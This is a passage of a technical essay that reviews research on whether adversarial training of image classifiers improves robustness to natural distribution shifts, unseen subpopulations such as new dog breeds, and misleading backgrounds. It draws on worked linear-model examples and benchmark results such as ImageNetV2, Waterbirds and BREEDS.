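Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness to corruptions or attacks predicts robustness to natural shifts, which would let researchers rely on the easier synthetic tests. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. The table gives all seven correlations from a fuller calculation in the same paper, which produced slightly different values for ImageNetV2.

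| Natural shift | Corruptions | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid, anchor frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB, anchor frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid, neighbouring frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB, neighbouring frames | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

Robustness to attacks predicts robustness to natural changes well only for neighbouring frames, where the changes are small. Robustness to fog and contrast correlates negatively with robustness on those frames, between −0.50 and −0.64, as one would expect if adversarially trained networks, which do badly on fog and contrast, account for much of the pattern.

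A fairly high correlation between robustness to a corruption and effective robustness does not guarantee that training on that corruption will help. Robustness to the brightness images in ImageNet-C had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but a ResNet-50 trained with brightness changes was 0.3 points below the ImageNetV2 trend.

### How close these shifts come to new breeds

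None of these tests was designed to exclude a kind of object from training. Neighbouring frames are near copies showing the same dog, so the gains on them are almost no evidence of better accuracy on another breed. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection process as closely as possible. ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and setting of objects, so it also tests reliance on backgrounds.

These datasets also differ from BREEDS in their classes. New photographs of a narrow ImageNet class such as "bloodhound" show much the same kind of animal as the training images, while every target image in BREEDS shows a kind absent from training. The video sets use broad categories, and some clips may show breeds that ImageNet lacks, but nobody controlled how many.

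Accuracy also falls less from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, by about 8.6 points for a typical strong model, whereas the BREEDS networks usually lost more than 30% of their accuracy. The natural shifts are therefore a useful check on whether adversarial training helps in general, but they can't replace a test with unseen subpopulations.

### Why so many models fall on one line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the work on trend lines to more than 3,000 trained models. The lines fit closely on several shifts, including ImageNetV2 (R² = 0.996 over 219 models) and a satellite-image task, FMoW-WILDS (0.984 over 162). Changing the amount of training data, the length of training or the model's settings moved models along the line but not off it.

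FMoW-WILDS is partly a subpopulation shift, because the score is the accuracy on the worst-performing region of the world. All the regions occur in the training data, though, and the test images are several years newer than the training images.

Miller and colleagues did not test adversarial training on these shifts. They cite earlier work, including that of Taori and colleagues, in which adversarial training and other interventions did not beat the standard trend on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet or FMoW-WILDS.

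A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose there are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, whose images scatter around the means μ and −μ with the same spread σ in every direction. In the shifted data, μ becomes aμ + bΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes cσ. For a linear classifier with weights θ, the two accuracies then satisfy

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2) = \frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1) + \frac{b}{c\,\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

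The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between θ and Δ. In a space with n dimensions, it is typically about 1/√n, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. With thousands of pixel values, the last term nearly vanishes, and every classifier falls close to a line of slope a/c, however its weights were chosen. Only a training method with some information about Δ could do much better. Adversarial training uses only source images, so in this model its classifiers should also fall close to the line.

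Adding equal noise in all directions breaks the linear relation between accuracy on the original and changed images if the images scatter more in some directions than in others. Penalising large weights then becomes an effective defence against the noise. Adversarial training does something similar in a linear classifier, since the worst change of length ε lowers the margin yθᵀx by ε‖θ‖. On CIFAR-10, as the theoretical model predicts for noise, the linear fit was poor for ordinary Gaussian noise (R² = 0.44) but good for noise that varied across directions as the images do (R² = 0.93).

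A change of breed is unlikely to be in a random direction, because coats and builds also vary among the breeds seen in training. So although the model explains why adversarial training could help with noise and not with a new dataset, it doesn't show whether adversarial training would help with unseen breeds.

Miller and colleagues also note that replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses is a trivial way to rise above the line. In the earlier example, standard models with 90% source accuracy reach 60% on the target, and those with 80% reach 48%. If a model with 90% source accuracy guesses at random on one in eight images in a ten-class task, its source accuracy falls to 80% and its target accuracy to 53.75%. Its effective robustness is then +5.75 points, even though it has become less accurate on both datasets.

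Random guessing of this kind never lowers relative accuracy if the model started out less accurate on the target than on the source. Adversarial training in BREEDS lowered relative accuracy by about 0.2 points on average, so at the same source accuracy, a standard network that sometimes guessed would have done about as well on unseen subpopulations as an adversarially trained one. This is a good reason not to read much into positive effective robustness when target accuracy has fallen.

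### Later tests of the trend

The trend does not always hold. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on tissue images from a new hospital. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse under the shift.

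Studies that include adversarial training have mostly found little benefit or some harm. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and reported a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within the same architecture. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that attacking each image separately gave limited improvement on new domains. Two variants whose alterations have a simpler structure, partly shared between images, did better than both standard and ordinary adversarial training on DomainBed, a collection of tests on domains absent from training.

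*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, using two types of perturbation limit and five budgets for each. Their ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was lower than that of standard networks. As in BREEDS, a lower ratio doesn't by itself show that a less accurate network is below the trend.

### Does more diverse training data help?

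Taori and colleagues name training on larger and more diverse datasets as the only intervention that improved robustness on several natural shifts. The gains on newly collected photographs were small and uneven, as the ImageNetV2 results show:

| Model | Extra training data | Ordinary accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images of 11,000 classes | 76.2 | +2.1 |
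| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | 85.1 | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images collected by Google | 88.3 | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | 79.2 | −0.2 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | ImageNet images of 21,841 classes | 84.8 | −1.4 |

The wide ResNet-101 was trained on about twice as many classes as the ResNet-152, yet it fell below the trend, so the number of classes can't be the whole explanation. Taori and colleagues had no direct measure of diversity. The models also differ in design and training method, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the data.

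Taori and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of training set size by shrinking ImageNet. They trained models on between 1/2 and 1/32 of the images, and separately on 500, 250 or 125 of the classes. Accuracy fell with less data, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. A random sample of ImageNet comes from the same sources as the full dataset and was collected in the same way, so this experiment varies the amount of data much more than its diversity.

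*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) gives stronger evidence for the role of data. OpenAI's CLIP model learns to match web images with their captions and classifies a photograph by choosing the phrase that fits best. It showed large robustness gains on ImageNet's natural shifts. The experiments ruled out training set size, the use of language and the form of the loss as the main causes, but changing the source of the training images substantially affected robustness.

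The size of CLIP's advantage depends on the baseline. Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, point out that the ImageNet test set matches the training data of ImageNet models but not of CLIP. When they controlled for accuracy on several test sets that together covered the training data of all the models, the gains in effective robustness shrank.

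Extra data doesn't always move a model off the usual trend either. Miller and colleagues found that networks trained first on ImageNet and then on satellite images were more accurate but stayed on that trend. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the same approach produced a different trend.

### Image-text models and breeds they have already seen

A model trained on hundreds of millions of web images has very probably seen papillons and Dalmatians. For someone who only wants correct labels, training on that much data may be the best solution available, because it includes the subpopulations that were missing. But testing the model on those breeds would measure how well it learnt them, not how it copes with unfamiliar ones.

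In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and Rusak (2023) removed images from LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images, until it was no more similar to the shifted test sets than ImageNet is. CLIP models trained on the remaining images did worse on some tests but still performed well overall, so near matches in the training data don't fully explain CLIP's results. The images were removed for their similarity to test images rather than by subpopulation, so other photographs of the same kinds of object could remain. Running the experiment on BREEDS would require removing every image of the test subpopulations, such as papillons.

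More data of the same kind may not add much robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four CLIP-type models with different training sets, whose error rates on ImageNet-R ranged only from 6.3% to 9.5%. Moving from 400 million images to a much larger set built by the same project lowered the error from 9.5% to 8.3%. The paper concludes that careful data selection matters more than volume.

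*Double Visual Defense* (2025) applies adversarial training to CLIP from the start, instead of adding it afterwards, and claims high robustness to attacks without losing general usefulness. The evidence on natural changes is less encouraging. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 image-text models, including six CLIP models with adversarial fine-tuning. These six averaged 34.17% on ImageNet-A, below ordinary CLIP, and were also less accurate on photographs of objects with misleading written labels attached.

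Jia and colleagues describe the two groups' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images as comparable. But among strong ImageNet models, a one-point difference in ordinary accuracy went with a difference of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. If CLIP models behave similarly, a small loss of ordinary accuracy could account for much of the gap between the two groups. SigLIP2, a newer family of image-text models, did better than both groups in nearly all the tests.

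Training on a large dataset does not make a model equally robust to every kind of image missing from that dataset. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that even a mild shift can reduce CLIP's accuracy disproportionately, compared with models trained from scratch, if that kind of shift is rare in the pre-training data. Further training on such a shift improved the models' robustness considerably. Rare dog breeds are probably well represented on the web, but unusual machine parts or new kinds of medical scan may not be, and an image-text model would then have the same difficulty with them as a network tested on BREEDS has with unseen subpopulations.

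## Adversarial training and reliance on backgrounds

A network trained on photographs of dogs on lawns may use the grass to recognise dogs. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, a 2022 study of adversarially trained ResNets, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi argue that adversarial training can strengthen this reliance. They argue that l2 attacks during training make spurious features more useful to a model, because an attacker with a limited budget has more features to alter when the model also uses the spurious ones. If they are right, adversarial training could make a network harder to attack but worse at recognising a dog on a sofa.

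This is surprising because a common explanation of adversarial attacks is that networks depend on spurious features, faint patterns that an attacker can easily manipulate. Moayeri and colleagues accept that some spurious features may work this way, but argue that others protect a model.

### A model with one core and one spurious feature

Their argument starts from linear regression. The quantity to predict is

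$$Y = \langle X, \theta^{\text{opt}}\rangle + W,$$

where X is a list of features drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The true weights θᵒᵖᵗ are zero for every spurious feature, and W is random label noise with standard deviation σ_w. A model with weights θ predicts ⟨X, θ⟩, and an attacker may add any δ whose l_p size is at most ε.

The worst δ increases the absolute error by exactly ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For an l2 attack, q is 2 and ‖θ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weights. For an l-infinity attack, q is 1 and ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. Squaring the enlarged error and averaging over the data gives the adversarial loss:

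$$L(\theta) = c_2\sigma^2 + \big(c_1\sigma + \varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2, \qquad \sigma^2 = (\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})^{\top}\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}}) + \sigma_w^2$$

Here σ² is the mean squared error without an attack. The constant c₁ is √(2/π), about 0.80, because a normal variable with standard deviation σ has an average absolute value of c₁σ. The constant c₂ is 1 − c₁², about 0.36. With ε = 0 the formula reduces to σ², the ordinary loss.

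Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The true weights are (1, 0) and σ_w is 0.1. The table gives the adversarial loss for five choices of weights, followed by the squared error without an attack when the correlation is 0.9 and when it is zero.

| Weights (core, spurious) | l2, ε = 0.1 | l2, ε = 1 | l-infinity, ε = 1 | Squared error, correlation 0.9 | Squared error, correlation 0 |
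|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.036 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.093 | 0.84 | 1.45 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| (0.44, 0.31) | 0.138 | 0.68 | 1.06 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| (0.47, 0) | 0.334 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| (0, 0) | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Standard training would give the weights (1, 0), which have the smallest squared error. Under an l2 budget of 1, their adversarial loss is 1.17, compared with 0.84 for (0.5, 0.5). Moving half the weight to the spurious feature raises σ² from 0.01 to 0.06, but it also lowers the norm of the weights from 1 to 0.71, which reduces the damage an attack can do. The best weights at this budget are about (0.44, 0.31). Shrinking the weights without using the spurious feature helps less, since the best such weights, about (0.47, 0), have a loss of 0.92.

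A budget of 1 is very large here because it can shift the core feature by a full standard deviation. Even a model that always predicts zero does better under such attacks than the true weights. With a budget of 0.1, the loss is 0.0360 for weights of (1, 0), 0.093 for the even split, and 0.0351 for weights of about (0.95, 0.05). A small l2 budget therefore puts only a very small weight on the spurious feature.

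Under an l-infinity limit, the attacker can alter each feature by the full budget, however much it alters the other. The penalty depends on the sum of the weights, which is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Spreading the weight across both features therefore only adds error, raising the loss from 1.17 to 1.45. In this example, the best spurious weight under l-infinity attacks is zero at every budget.

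The result changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its standard deviation is 3 instead of 1, a weight of 0.17 has the same effect on the prediction as 0.5 did before, so an attack of a given size changes the prediction less. The equivalent of the even split then has a loss of 0.77 under an l-infinity attack of size 1, below the 1.17 for the true weights.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern numerically with two core and three spurious features. The spurious features' share of the total squared weight grew with the budget of l1 or l2 attacks. With l1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes to the features, this share levelled off at three fifths, the proportion of features that are spurious. Training against l1 attacks penalises the largest single weight, which favours giving every feature the same weight.

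If the two features are no longer correlated at test time, the squared error of (0.5, 0.5) rises from 0.06 to 0.51, while that of (1, 0) stays at 0.01. For a classifier that predicts only whether Y is positive, accuracy would fall from 92% to 75% with (0.5, 0.5) and stay at 97% with (1, 0).

Comparing models that both account for attacks is fairer. The best weights on the core feature alone have a squared error of 0.29 whether or not the correlation holds. The best weights on both features have an error of 0.11 while the correlation holds, but 0.42 once it breaks. Moayeri and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they added random noise to the relations among their five features. The model with access to all the features sometimes had the lower loss before the change but was consistently more vulnerable to it.

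The model makes the strong simplifying assumption that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, which fits a dog and a lawn better than a dog and the colour of its coat. It also assumes unlimited training data, with which standard training would ignore the spurious feature completely. Real networks already use backgrounds after standard training, so the practical question is whether adversarial training makes them rely on backgrounds more.

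### Tests on twenty trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues looked for this effect in their twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks. These were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s with l2 budgets from 0.25 to 5, including the 0.5 and 1 of BREEDS, or l-infinity budgets from 0.5 to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The comparison with standard networks covered five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Measure | l2 networks | l-infinity networks |
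|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Accuracy as a share of ImageNet accuracy | Lower than standard | Lower than standard |
| RIVAL10 | Sensitivity to noise on the object relative to noise on the background | Falls as the budget grows | Falls as the budget grows |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Sensitivity to noise on core regions relative to spurious ones | Falls as the budget grows | No consistent fall |
| ImageNet-9 | Accuracy lost when backgrounds no longer match the class | Larger than standard in 9 of 10 | Larger than standard in 5 of 10 |
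| Waterbirds | Accuracy lost when birds appear on the wrong background | Larger than standard in 10 of 10 | Larger than standard in 6 of 10 |

Moayeri and colleagues contrast ObjectNet with ImageNet-C, whose corruptions affect both objects and backgrounds but keep objects on their usual backgrounds. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was a roughly constant share of ordinary accuracy, with or without adversarial training. The contrast is consistent with reliance on backgrounds, but ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint, which may explain the result instead.

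RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M allow a more direct test because they mark which part of each image matters. Researchers add noise to one region at a time and measure how far accuracy falls. A network that loses more accuracy when the noise is on the background than when it is on the object depends more on the background. The effect can be large even for a standard ResNet-50. In one example from *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), corrupting a spurious background region reduced the network's accuracy from 96.9% to 23.1%.

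The results for l-infinity training differ between the two datasets. RIVAL10 has only ten broad classes, often with quite different backgrounds, while Salient ImageNet-1M keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that with so many classes, smaller changes are enough to make a background indicate the wrong class. In terms of their model, the spurious features in Salient ImageNet-1M would have a smaller scale, and l-infinity training would not favour them. This is a conjecture, as they did not measure the scales.

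ImageNet-9 groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad categories and replaces the background of every image. The new background comes from another image of the same category in one version and from a randomly chosen image in the other. Both versions contain pasted objects, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, isolates the effect of a mismatched background fairly well.

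A standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the backgrounds no longer matched the objects, while a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an l2 budget of 5 lost 18.9%. However, the adversarially trained network had only 56.13% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, and its budget was five times the larger of the two budgets in BREEDS.

Waterbirds has two classes, birds that live on water and birds that live on land. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water or forest, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes. In training, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background, but in the test set only half do. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives the sizes of the four training groups:

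| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images and half the test images. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's earlier layers fixed and trained a new final layer on this data. Every network adversarially trained with l2 perturbations had a larger accuracy gap between images with matching and mismatched backgrounds than the standard network of the same architecture. The gap generally grew with the size of the perturbations allowed in training.

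Only the final layer was new, so the larger gaps have two possible explanations. Adversarial training may have made background features more prominent, as the linear model predicts. It may also have removed fine details that distinguish one bird from another, leaving the final layer with little to use except the background. Either would reduce accuracy on images of ducks in a forest, but only the first involves an attacker who must spread a limited budget.

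A further experiment by Moayeri and colleagues comes closer to testing that mechanism. They tinted the CIFAR-10 training images so that the colour mostly matched the class, red for five classes and green for the other five, and trained networks on them with standard training. They then attacked the networks on test images in which the tint was still a reliable clue to the class. Networks trained with a stronger correlation between tint and class were more accurate under attack, and this gain was up to four times as large as the gain without an attack.

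The tint offered protection because it raised one colour channel by a quarter of its full range, far more than a typical small attack can undo. The experiment shows that a spurious feature can help against attacks as long as the correlation holds, but not that adversarial training on natural photographs finds and uses such features.

### Could lower accuracy explain the larger gaps?

Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on ordinary images, and weaker networks may depend more on backgrounds regardless of how they were trained. According to *Corner Cases* (2025), the researchers who created ImageNet-9 concluded that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds. A larger gap after adversarial training could therefore reflect a generally weaker classifier.

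Lower accuracy can also hide an effect, because a weak network has fewer percentage points to lose. Moayeri and colleagues give this as a possible reason why some of their wider ResNet-50s had smaller gaps after adversarial training. Dividing the gap by accuracy corrects for this but, like relative accuracy, tends to make weak networks look worse.

Comparing the l2 and l-infinity networks avoids much of the problem, since the two sets lost similar amounts of accuracy. The table gives their percentage accuracies on ordinary ImageNet, where standard training gave 69.79% for ResNet-18 and 75.80% for ResNet-50.

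| Budgets (l2 and l-infinity) | ResNet-18, l2 | ResNet-18, l-infinity | ResNet-50, l2 | ResNet-50, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.5 | 67.43 | 66.13 | 74.14 | 73.73 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 65.49 | 63.46 | 73.16 | 72.05 |
| 1 and 2 | 62.32 | 59.63 | 70.43 | 69.10 |
| 3 and 4 | 53.12 | 52.49 | 62.83 | 63.86 |
| 5 and 8 | 45.59 | 42.11 | 56.13 | 54.53 |

More l2 than l-infinity networks had larger gaps than with standard training (nine against five on ImageNet-9 and ten against six on Waterbirds), suggesting that l2 training more often increases reliance on backgrounds. Lower accuracy alone would not explain this difference, because the l2 network is the more accurate in nine of the ten pairs. The result fits the linear model, in which l-infinity attacks favour spurious features only if those features have a large scale. It is the best evidence in the study that the type of attack matters,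 although the counts are small and do not show how far each network was from the standard one.

The ImageNet-9 result contains another useful comparison, if Moayeri and colleagues mean that nine of the ten l2 networks had larger gaps than both standard networks. At least two of the three ResNet-50s with l2 budgets of 1 or less would then have had a larger gap than the standard ResNet-18, even though all three are more accurate than it is. (For Waterbirds they say explicitly that they compared networks of the same architecture. For ImageNet-9 the wording leaves this open.)

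Moayeri and colleagues repeated the tests with other architectures, including ten adversarially trained wide ResNet-50s and five further designs with an l2 budget of 3. The results were similar overall, and the wide ResNet-50 with an l2 budget of 5 had a background gap 50% larger than that of its standard version. These networks also lost accuracy, in one case falling from 64.25% to 43.32%, so the tests show that the pattern is common but do not remove lower accuracy as a confound.

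Another dataset, from *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), gives a lopsided comparison. It has 75 images for each of 100 spurious features, all showing the feature without the object, such as bird feeders with no hummingbird or graffiti with no freight car. For the feeders, a network's score is the chance that it gives a photograph of a real hummingbird a higher hummingbird probability than it gives a picture of a feeder alone. The scores are then averaged over all 100 features. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance.

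Two adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored 0.630 and 0.651, while three standard models trained on the same ImageNet data scored between 0.803 and 0.882. But the standard models have newer designs and reach 81% to 87% ordinary accuracy, compared with about 57% and 58% for the ResNet-50s. One of the adversarially trained networks was also used to help select the images, which probably made the test harder for it. A standard ResNet-50 would have been a much better comparison. All the models trained only on ImageNet were strongly affected, and the paper concludes that the effect comes more from the training set than from the classifier.

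### When l-infinity attacks can help

Some of the wide ResNet-50s seemed to rely less on backgrounds after l-infinity training. The linear model can explain why a network would ignore a spurious feature, but not why adversarial training would reduce its reliance on one compared with standard training. Moayeri and colleagues left this question unresolved. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers a possible answer.

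Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attacks change whenever the model does. Wang and colleagues replace it with a two-stage procedure. They train a linear classifier on unaltered data, use it once to compute an attack on every training example, and then train a second classifier on the altered examples. They test the second classifier on unaltered data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

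The data have two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. The core feature scatters around μ₁ when y = 1 and around −μ₁ when y = −1. The spurious feature scatters around μ₂ or −μ₂, but the sign matches the class only with probability ζ, which sets the strength of the correlation. Each feature has a separability, m, which compares the distance between its two clusters with their spread. If the spread is 1 in every direction, m is the squared length of the feature's μ.

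According to Wang and colleagues' analysis, both L-infinity and L2 attacks can increase reliance on the spurious feature when it is easier to separate than the core feature and the correlation is strong. L-infinity attacks can reduce that reliance over a broad range of separabilities when the correlation is moderate. They can also reduce it when the correlation is very strong, if the core feature is easier to separate. L2 attacks gave no consistent gain. They produced scattered improvements, but these did not persist at neighbouring settings, and Wang and colleagues attribute them to noise.

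A simplified version of this set-up shows why the two kinds of attack differ. Suppose that each feature is a single number with a spread of 1 around its cluster centre and that the classifier comes from a least-squares fit. Within the class y = 1, the spurious feature has an average of k = (2ζ − 1)μ₂ and a variance of v = 1 + 4ζ(1 − ζ)μ₂². The ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight after training on unaltered data is

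$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = \frac{k}{v\,\mu_1}.$$

An l-infinity attack subtracts ε from both averages and doesn't change the variances, so the ratio becomes (k − ε)/(v(μ₁ − ε)). For a small attack, the ratio falls exactly when k is less than μ₁, because subtracting the same amount from both averages removes a larger share of the smaller one. The spurious feature therefore loses influence if μ₂ is less than twice μ₁ when ζ = 0.75, or less than about 1.1 times μ₁ when ζ = 0.95.

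An l2 attack changes each feature in proportion to its weight. It reduces the core feature's average by a fraction c, where c is ε divided by the length of the weight vector, and the spurious feature's average by a fraction c/v. Since v is greater than 1 whenever the correlation is imperfect, the spurious feature's average shrinks by a smaller fraction, and the feature's relative weight rises.

Small attacks have a modest effect. With μ₁ = μ₂ = 1 and ζ = 0.75, the classifier is 82.3% accurate once the correlation is broken. An l-infinity attack of 0.1 on the training data raises accuracy to 82.7%. An l2 attack of 0.14, which Wang and colleagues would treat as comparable for two features, lowers accuracy to 82.0%.

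Both studies therefore give more reason to doubt l2 training than l-infinity training. Wang and colleagues also ran ordinary adversarial training, with a new attack at every step, and its results matched those of the two-stage version. But all of their experiments used linear classifiers on artificial two-dimensional data. They point out that separability is hard to measure in real images, so nobody can yet use their conditions to predict whether l-infinity training would make a given photograph classifier rely less on backgrounds such as grass.

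### Rare groups and difficult classes

Adversarial training may also sacrifice accuracy on groups that are rare in the training data, such as the 56 waterbirds on land. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, proved a version of this for linear classifiers with two normally distributed classes, one more common than the other. Making the classifier robust generally lowers accuracy on both classes, and the imbalance lowers it further on the rare class. The accuracy gap between the two classes always grows.

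In an example of this, the common class is about 7.4 times as frequent as the rare one. Four strong features average 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and 48 weak features average 0.5 and −0.5. All have a standard deviation of 1. A standard classifier uses every feature and mislabels less than 0.1% of either class.

An l-infinity attack of size 0.75 can reverse the averages of the weak features, so the robust classifier gives them no weight. The attack also cuts the averages of the strong features from 1 to 0.25. With so little evidence left, the best strategy under attack is to favour the common class heavily. On unaltered data, the robust classifier then mislabels half of the rare class and almost none of the common one. If the classes were equally common, it would mislabel only about 2% of each, so the imbalance causes nearly all the harm.

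Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on a class even when the class isn't rare. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where every class is equally common, produced large accuracy gaps between classes that had nearly the same accuracy under standard training. Classes that are hard to tell apart, such as cats and dogs, tended to become even harder to classify. The same could plausibly happen to unusual breeds, but the study compared whole classes, not kinds within a class.

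Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, tested a different risk, using a version of Waterbirds with random backgrounds. Their attacks darkened, brightened or blurred only the bird. With 20 training images, adversarial training lowered accuracy under the same attack used in training. It helped against blur by 50 images, and against lighting changes once there were around 200.

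They attribute this to such attacks removing information about the bird. When examples are scarce, a model trained on the attacked images relies less on the bird and more on accidental differences between images. The background carried no information about the class, so the experiment does not test the effect of misleading backgrounds. It does show that weakening the core feature during training can backfire, which may also explain the larger gaps on the original Waterbirds.

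### Misleading backgrounds and unseen breeds

Moayeri and colleagues study what they call correlation shifts, such as landbirds on water, rather than diversity shifts, such as new breeds. A classifier that ignored the water would do well on the landbirds, but one that has never seen a papillon may fail to recognise the dog even if it ignores the sofa in the background.

The linear example can include both problems. Suppose the core feature is the output of a dog detector that works perfectly on familiar breeds. On a new breed, its output has a correlation of only 0.6 with the true signal, and the background may either keep its correlation of 0.9 with the signal or lose it. The table gives the squared error for the true weights and for the even split, with all variances still at 1 and label noise at 0.1.

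| Test images | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar breeds, usual backgrounds | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Familiar breeds, unrelated backgrounds | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| New breed, usual backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| New breed, unrelated backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.91 |

If the new breed appears on the usual backgrounds, relying on them reduces the error from 0.81 to 0.28, because the grass still indicates a dog when the detector is unsure. A method that increases reliance on backgrounds could therefore do worse on Waterbirds but better on a test with new breeds. The exact errors depend on the assumed correlations, but relying on backgrounds helps with the new breed as long as the background predicts the class better than the weakened detector does.

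The two problems coincide when a new kind of object also appears in new surroundings. If a classifier's training images show bears only in forests, a picture of a polar bear on ice differs from them in both the animal's coat and the background. In the table, this is the worst case for the even split.

A missing subpopulation and a broken correlation can also share a cause. *Spurious Features Everywhere* traces harmful spurious features to subpopulations in the training data. For example, networks learn to associate feeders with hummingbirds from images of hummingbirds at feeders. Images of a hummingbird species that people photograph only in the wild would lack feeders, so if that species were missing from the training data, a network would face a new subpopulation and a broken correlation at the same time.

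In BREEDS, the unseen dog breeds probably appear in similar places to the breeds seen in training, so a stronger reliance on backgrounds may have helped with dogs and hurt with animals whose seen and unseen subpopulations live in different habitats. The small changes in target accuracy aren't enough to determine how much each effect contributed.

The method behind ImageNet-9 could separate the effect of the backgrounds from that of the animals themselves. Researchers would cut the unseen animals out of the target images and paste them onto backgrounds from source images of either the same superclass or a different one. If adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than standard ones when the background came from the wrong superclass, they would be relying more on backgrounds. If they did worse even when the background came from the right superclass, the problem would lie in how they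 represent the animals.

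## Retraining the last layer on the new subpopulations

A network may mislabel a papillon because its internal features don't capture what papillons have in common with other dogs, or because its last layer weights those features wrongly. To find out which, Santurkar and colleagues ran a second test on BREEDS, keeping each network's earlier layers fixed and retraining the last layer on photographs of the target subpopulations. After this retraining, the ResNet-50s adversarially trained with the smaller budget beat the standard ResNet-50s on all four tasks, but the ResNet-18s trained the same way did worse than the standard ResNet-18s on all four.

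### What retraining measures

The earlier layers of a network turn an image x into a list of numbers φ(x), its features. A ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 has 512 of them and a ResNet-50 has 2,048. The last layer gives each superclass k a score,

$$s_k(x) = w_k^{\top}\varphi(x) + b_k,$$

and the network answers with the highest-scoring superclass. Retraining leaves φ alone and looks for new weights w and b that make the loss small on target images.

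A small example shows why this can help. Suppose one feature responds to drooping ears and another to a dog-like muzzle. Every dog in the source domain scores (1, 0.5), and every other animal scores (0, 0). The boundary with the widest margin gives the ears twice the weight of the muzzle and classifies an animal as a dog if ears + 0.5 × muzzle exceeds 0.625. A papillon with upright ears scores (0, 0.5), for a total of 0.25, so the network does not classify it as a dog. The muzzle feature alone would be enough to recognise it, and a refitted layer would use that feature.

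The error on the target domain therefore has two parts:

$$100\% - \text{target} = (100\% - \text{retrained}) + (\text{retrained} - \text{target})$$

The first bracket is the error that remains after refitting, which mostly reflects the features. The second is the error that refitting removes, which reflects how badly the source-trained last layer used those features. For the standard ResNet-50 on Living-17, the two parts are 14.0 and 27.7 points, so most of the error came from the last layer.

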